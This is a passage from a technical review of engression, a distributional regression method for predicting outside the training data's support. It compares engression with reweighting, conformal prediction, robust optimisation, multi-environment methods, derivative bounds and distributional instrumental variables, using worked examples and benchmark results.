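Shen and Meinshausen connect this result with their guarantee for quantiles, but for a whole 95% interval that guarantee does not extend far enough beyond the data to explain the result fully. Good coverage over half or more of the covariate's distribution must also depend on the fitted functions extrapolating roughly correctly. Average coverage over a test set can also be good even when intervals are too wide in one region and too narrow in another.

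### Unseen combinations of covariates

Šola and colleagues tested engression on a different form of out-of-support prediction. Covariates vary one at a time in their training data and several at a time in their test data, as when researchers predict the effect of a drug combination from tests of single drugs. Each covariate stays within its training range, but the combinations are new.

Noise inside the function can also help with predicting unseen combinations of covariates. Suppose that Y = g(X₁ + X₂ + η), where each covariate ranges from 0 to 2 and at least one is zero in every training observation. The sum X₁ + X₂ is then at most 2 in training but can reach 4 in the test data, so predicting a combination can require extrapolating g. DExtrI, the method of Šola and colleagues, builds on this by adding a separate function of each covariate to one or more such interaction terms, and it also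 uses the energy loss. Their identification theorem assumes unbounded noise, an interaction part that is strictly monotone in the noise, and stronger conditions on the form of the functions.

The baselines were ordinary engression, an L2 network, and an additive network, which learns one function per covariate and sums them. On a cancer drug screen with 11,856 single-drug observations for training and 358,560 combination measurements for testing, DExtrI had a squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.48 for engression, 1.68 for the additive network and 2.52 for the L2 network. On ALMANAC, a larger screen, the additive network had the lowest error (0.73), and engression (0.86) did slightly worse than the L2 network (0.81).

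Eight further tasks were to predict the validation error of small neural networks from five of their settings, with only 39 training observations per task. Engression's prediction error was 31% to 50% lower than the L2 network's on all eight. It was lower than the additive network's on four tasks and higher on the other four. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven tasks and engression on the other.

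The results varied much more on six data sets where the training observations had at most one covariate far from its baseline. The table gives squared errors for the smallest training sets, scaled so that an error of 1 is about the variance of the outcome in the training data.

| Data set | Share used for training | Engression | L2 network | Additive network | DExtrI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 10% | 0.70 | 1.76 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
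| Power plant | 10% | 13.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 5.05 |
| California housing | 5% | 6.82 | 5.92 | 8.81 | 5.28 |
| Abalone age | 12% | 6.41 | 3.26 | 10.4 | 2.64 |
| Airfoil noise | 10% | 12.9 | 4.54 | 15.0 | 2.99 |
| Gas turbine | 10% | 36.0 | 7.48 | 47.0 | 1.28 |

On the gas turbine data, engression's typical error was about six training standard deviations. Larger training sets reduced the error, but when trained on 25% of the data, engression still had a squared error of 4.31, compared with 0.65 for the L2 network. On the housing data, engression overtook the L2 network as the training set grew. The comparison is not independent, because Shen is an author of both methods, and its authors had an interest in promoting their new method over engression. It still shows clear cases in which engression extrapolates worse than an ordinary network. These cases don't contradict the theorems, which cover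 only a single covariate, but they are evidence against using engression as an all-purpose method.

### Later applications

Most later applications use engression's fitted distribution and do not depend on the extrapolation theory. In *Modeling uncertainty with engression*, Kraft, Stalder and colleagues, including Shen and Meinshausen, combine it with a recurrent network, which suits time series, to predict river runoff from rainfall with estimates of uncertainty. In *UQ-SHRED*, Gao, Bao and colleagues (2026) reconstruct whole fields, such as sea-surface temperatures, from a few sensors and report well-calibrated intervals. Their theorem, like Proposition 1 for engression, concerns the distribution on the training support. *Mixed Engression* (2026) treats outcomes that combine several data types. In its simulations, which also test fit, engression methods came closer to the true distribution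 than distributional forests and nearest-neighbour methods.

*Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) sets aside the extrapolation guarantees, arguing that real spatiotemporal data violate the monotonicity assumption. It uses engression because passing noise through a nonlinear network gives flexible forecast distributions. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of probabilistic forecasting methods and finds that none is best across all settings.

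The extrapolation idea has influenced work on climate models and, in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026), on language models. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a climate model with neural components that must transfer to a somewhat different domain. To make them more robust, the paper adds normal noise to the inputs during training and raises or lowers the noise according to how much the fit deteriorates. Engression, by contrast, gains information beyond the support from noise that was already acting on the covariate when the data were generated. Noise added during training changes the inputs but not the recorded outcomes, so it can smooth the fitted function but cannot supply new observations of the true one.

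## Engression and other kinds of robustness to covariate shift

Engression's extrapolation theory addresses covariate shift in which X moves outside the training support while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. The analyst has one training sample of independent observations from a single distribution and no test data, and need not know the test distribution. Shen and Meinshausen point out that most earlier work on distribution shift relies on knowing the test distribution or on having training data from several sources.

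### Reweighting the training data

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, trace to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. It rewrites the average loss on the test distribution as a weighted average on the training distribution:

E_test[loss] = E_train[w(X) × loss], where w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

The distribution of Y given X is the same in the training and test data, so the weight w depends only on the densities of X. An analyst who can estimate w can fit the model to the weighted training data.

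Suppose that X is uniform on [0, 2] in training. If X is uniform on [1, 2] in the test data, w is 2 on that interval and 0 below it, and the method works. If X is uniform on [1, 3] in the test data, w is 1 between 1 and 2, but above 2 the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined on half of the test distribution. The weighted training loss covers only the other half, so predictions above 2 do not affect it. Theory for importance weighting therefore usually assumes that w is bounded, which rules out test values outside the training support.

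If the noise range is 0.5 and the premises of Theorem 4 hold (the theorem allows a bounded support such as [0, 2]), engression recovers the median up to 2.5. The interval from 2 to 2.5 contains half of the test distribution's mass outside the training support and a quarter of its total mass. Engression does not guarantee exact recovery between 2.5 and 3. If all slopes lie between 0 and L, the largest possible disagreement between two candidate medians, averaged over the test distribution, is L/16, compared with L/4 for L1 regression.

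A few training observations above 2 would make the weights finite but unstable. If 1% of the training distribution were spread evenly between 2 and 3, the weight there would be 50. In a sample of 1,000, about ten observations would then carry half the total weight, and the usual formula gives an effective sample size of about 39.

Conformal prediction, which produces prediction intervals for almost any regression method, has the same problem. In the simplest version, the analyst fits a model, computes its absolute errors on held-out observations, and uses roughly their 95% quantile as the half-width of the interval. If new observations come from the same distribution, the intervals cover at least 95% of them on average. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by weighting each held-out error by w. The extended method also gives some weight to the new observation,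 whose unknown error it treats as infinite.

With 1,000 held-out observations and 1% of the training distribution above 2, a new observation there has 50/1,050, or 4.8%, of the total weight, which is just below the 5% limit for a finite 95% interval. With only 0.5% of the distribution above 2, its share is 9% and the interval is the whole real line. With no training data there, the weight is infinite and the interval is never finite. Engression's intervals remain finite outside the support, but their coverage there depends on a correct model. The coverage of conformal intervals doesn't depend on a correct model, as long as the weights are known and finite.

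### Worst cases and several environments

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of distributions, usually all those within some distance of the training distribution. This bounds the average loss under every distribution in the set. Whether the set allows for extrapolation depends on how distance is measured. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a test distribution that puts any probability on values above 2 is infinitely far from the training distribution, so no set with a finite radius contains the uniform distribution on [1, 3].

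The Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into another. It allows the supports to differ. For example, the uniform distributions on [0, 2] and [1, 3] are a distance of 1 apart. But if Y = sX exactly, each point moves by s in Y as well as by 1 in X, so the set needs a radius of √(1 + s²) to include the true test distribution. To choose the radius, the analyst must already know roughly how steep the function is outside the support. A set this large also contains distributions in which Y given X has changed, and guarding against those can make the predictions needlessly cautious.

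Some of Meinshausen's earlier work, with Bühlmann, Peters and Rothenhäusler, instead uses training data from several environments, such as hospitals or experimental conditions. The table describes the standard linear versions of these methods.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin effects (2015) | The coefficients differ between groups | The best explained variance in the worst group |
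| Invariant causal prediction (2016) | Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment | With a chosen confidence, every covariate it selects is a direct cause of Y |
| Anchor regression (2021) | An observed outside variable, the anchor, shifts the data linearly | The smallest worst-case squared error over shifts like those the anchor causes, up to a chosen strength |

Invariant causal prediction searches for sets of covariates that predict Y in the same way in every environment, and selects the covariates that all these sets share. Anchor regression adds a penalty on the part of the prediction error that the anchor can explain. Both methods can cope with some changes in Y given X, which engression can't. But they need variation between environments, and these versions extrapolate only linearly.

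### Other assumptions about the function

Like engression, several other methods are designed to predict outside the support, but they restrict the function instead of the noise. Christiansen and colleagues (2021) assume that the function continues linearly beyond the support. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that its derivatives of some chosen order are no more extreme outside the support than inside. They start from a point in the support, extend the function with a Taylor expansion, and replace the unknown derivative with its smallest and largest values inside the support. They repeat this for every starting point and keep the tightest lower and upper bounds.

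The function u + u² from the earlier examples shows how much the choice of assumption matters. On [0, 2], its slope runs from 1 to 5 and its second derivative is always 2. Unlimited data on that interval would give these medians outside it:

| Assumption | Median at x = 2.5 | Median at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 8.75 | 12 |
| Linear continuation | 8.5 | 11 |
| Slope no more extreme than inside | 6.5 to 8.5 | 7 to 11 |
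| Second derivative no more extreme than inside | 8.75 | 12 |
| Monotone function with pre-additive noise, range 0.5 | 8.75 | at least 8.75 |

The bounds based on the slope miss the true value at both points, because the slope exceeds 5 as soon as x passes 2. Those based on the second derivative are exact, but only because the function is quadratic. Data inside the support can't show which order of derivative is right. But the bounds work with any regression method and wherever the noise enters, and they widen as the prediction becomes less certain. Pfister and Bühlmann show that the midpoint between the bounds minimises the worst-case squared error under their assumption. They also suggest a warning score for extrapolation, which is the gap between the bounds divided by the standard deviation of the residuals. Engression gives no comparable warning, because its output doesn't show where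 the guarantee ends.

Dong and Ma (2023) study functions that are sums of one function per covariate. Their guarantee is for the average error under a new joint distribution in which no single covariate has shifted much. It therefore covers new combinations of familiar values, but not the error at a particular point outside the support. The DExtrI method of Šola and colleagues also predicts outcomes for new combinations, and it allows interactions between covariates by placing noise inside the interactions.

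Buriticá and Engelke define extrapolation relative to the sample instead of the support. In many environmental applications, the covariate has no fixed upper limit, but any sample has a largest value. Their progression method transforms X and Y so that both follow a Laplace distribution, using a standard model from extreme value theory for the tails. It assumes that on this scale the median of Y is roughly linear in x when x is large. The method fits a line and transforms it back, which can give a curve on the original scale.

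The assumption holds for many pre-additive models, and for many post-additive models if the noise does not have much heavier tails than the signal. Under further conditions on the tails, the relative error of the median goes to zero as extrapolation begins further into the tail. But a small relative error can be a large absolute error when the outcome is large. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the covariate is bounded, as in the [0, 2] example.

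Buriticá and Engelke compared progression with engression on samples of 1,000 observations, with the noise added after the function. The two methods performed similarly on three functions of one covariate, though engression underestimated the slope of a cubic and progression overestimated a quadratic. With two covariates and an additive function, progression had the lowest errors under every shift tested. With five covariates and an interaction, engression did best on both tests that shifted a covariate's mean. This result is independent evidence that engression can extrapolate well even when the noise is not added before the function, where its theory assumes it is.

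### Can the data show where the noise enters?

The main objection to engression is that it replaces one untestable assumption about the function outside the data with another about where the noise enters. Shen and Meinshausen don't answer this directly, but their motivation for the method implies a reply: monotonicity is a much weaker assumption than linearity, and noise inside the function leaves traces in the data.

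The pre-additive model assumes less about the function than linear continuation does, but it also restricts the noise, which linear continuation does not. For example, a straight-line median with noise that grows steadily with x satisfies linear continuation but not the pre-additive model. Neither assumption implies the other, so which is more plausible depends on the application.

The claim about traces is stronger. Under an increasing pre-additive model without the linear term, every quantile curve is the median curve shifted sideways by a constant, the matching quantile of the noise. Under a post-additive model, the constant shift is up or down instead.

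With g(u) = u + u² again and noise uniform on [−0.5, 0.5] added inside the function, the 90% quantile at x equals the median at x + 0.4 for every x from 0 to 1.6. If the noise were instead added after the function and uniform on [−1, 1], the 90% quantile would lie 0.8 above the median everywhere. The median curve would then have to shift sideways by 0.52 to match the 90% quantile at x = 0, but by only 0.25 at x = 1. The pre-additive model requires the same shift at every x, so an analyst with enough data could rule it out.

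Some of these checks involve values of g beyond the support. For example, the 90% quantile at x = 1.9 and the 80% quantile at x = 2 must both equal g(2.3). But the checks need enough different covariate values. With only two, as in Proposition 6, a pre-additive model can match post-additive data exactly.

The extrapolation can be wrong even if the model passes every check. Suppose X is the dose of a drug and the body absorbs at most 2 units, so that Y = g(min(X, 2) + η). On [0, 2] this is identical to Y = g(X + η). Engression predicts a median of 8.75 at x = 2.5, but the true median is g(2) = 6. It has learned g(2.5) correctly from the noise, but it wrongly assumes that raising the dose from 2 to 2.5 has the same effect as a noise value of 0.5. No data from [0, 2] could reveal this error.

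The reply is therefore half right. Data inside the support can refute the pre-additive model, but they can't show that the model continues to hold outside it. Being refutable is still an advantage over linear continuation, which is compatible with any data inside the support. To use this advantage, analysts would have to compare the quantile curves directly. Shen and Meinshausen instead infer from engression's accuracy that pre-additive models suit many real data sets. This inference is weak because engression also performed well in Buriticá and Engelke's post-additive simulations.

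### Changes in Y given X, and hidden confounding

If the relationship between X and Y changes, engression still predicts Y from the old relationship. For example, a new type of engine could change the nitrogen oxide level that accompanies a given hydrocarbon reading. *Generalization Beyond Observations* (Shen, 2025) presents separate methods for this problem and for hidden confounding. Like engression, both fit whole distributions.

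For changes in Y given X, Henzi, Shen, Law and Bühlmann proposed invariant probabilistic prediction. It uses training data from several environments and assumes that Y depends on X and noise through the same function in all of them. If a hidden variable affects both X and that noise, the distribution of Y given X can still differ between environments. The method computes a risk for each environment, such as the energy loss, and minimises

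average risk + λ × (average squared difference between the risks of two environments),

where the second average runs over all ordered pairs, including each environment paired with itself. With λ = 0 and the energy loss, this is ordinary engression on the pooled data, if the environments have equal weight. A larger λ favours models that perform equally well everywhere. For example, suppose one model has risks of 0.4 and 0.8 in two environments and another has 0.65 in both. The first has the lower average, 0.6, but its penalty is 0.08, so with λ = 1 the second model wins. Equal risks are not necessarily low risks, however, and too large a λ could select a model that is uniformly poor.

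Shen describes a test on single-cell data that involved predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. The training data came from ten environments, one without interventions and nine with them. The 50 test environments involved interventions on unobserved genes. Shen reports that invariant probabilistic prediction was more robust in these test environments than methods that target only the mean.

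Hidden confounding matters when the aim is to predict the effect of setting X to a value. If doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, outcomes at high doses reflect the illness as well as the drug. Engression estimates the outcomes of patients who received dose x, which can differ from what would happen if everyone received it. Confounding can also undermine the extrapolation, since the theory assumes that the noise is independent of X.

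The distributional instrumental variable method of Holovchak, Saengkyongam, Meinshausen and Shen (2025) uses an instrument Z. This is a variable that affects X, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects Y only through X. The model is

X = g(Z, η_X) and Y = f(X, η_Y),

where the two noise terms may depend on each other. The program fits the joint distribution of X and Y given Z with the energy loss, using a shared random input to make the noise terms dependent. To simulate an intervention, it fixes x, draws η_Y afresh from its overall distribution, and computes f(x, η_Y).

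The identification theorem assumes that g is strictly monotone in η_X, so that the rank of X among observations with the same Z reveals η_X. Comparing observations with equal η_X but different X then removes the confounding. The theorem also requires every value of η_X to be possible at every x. Under these conditions, the observed data determine the distribution of Y under an intervention for every x in the support of X. The theorem doesn't extend to x outside the support.

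Fitting the whole distribution can help where standard instrumental variable regression fails. Shen's *Distribution is All You Need?* gives an example with one binary instrument and two treatments with linear effects. Two-stage least squares cannot separate the two effects because it uses only the mean of each treatment given the instrument. The full distributions are enough to separate them if the instrument does more than shift each treatment by a constant.

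In one simulation Shen presents, the instrument changed the spread of X but not its mean. The distributional method had a mean squared error of 0.002, while five alternatives had errors from 0.675 to 142. When the instrument affected the mean strongly, the best alternative came close, with an error of 0.005. The first setting violates the theorem's condition on η_X at every x except zero, because X is the product of Z and η_X, and Z is bounded. So the method was accurate somewhat beyond what the theorem guarantees, though the data still came from a model of the form it assumes.
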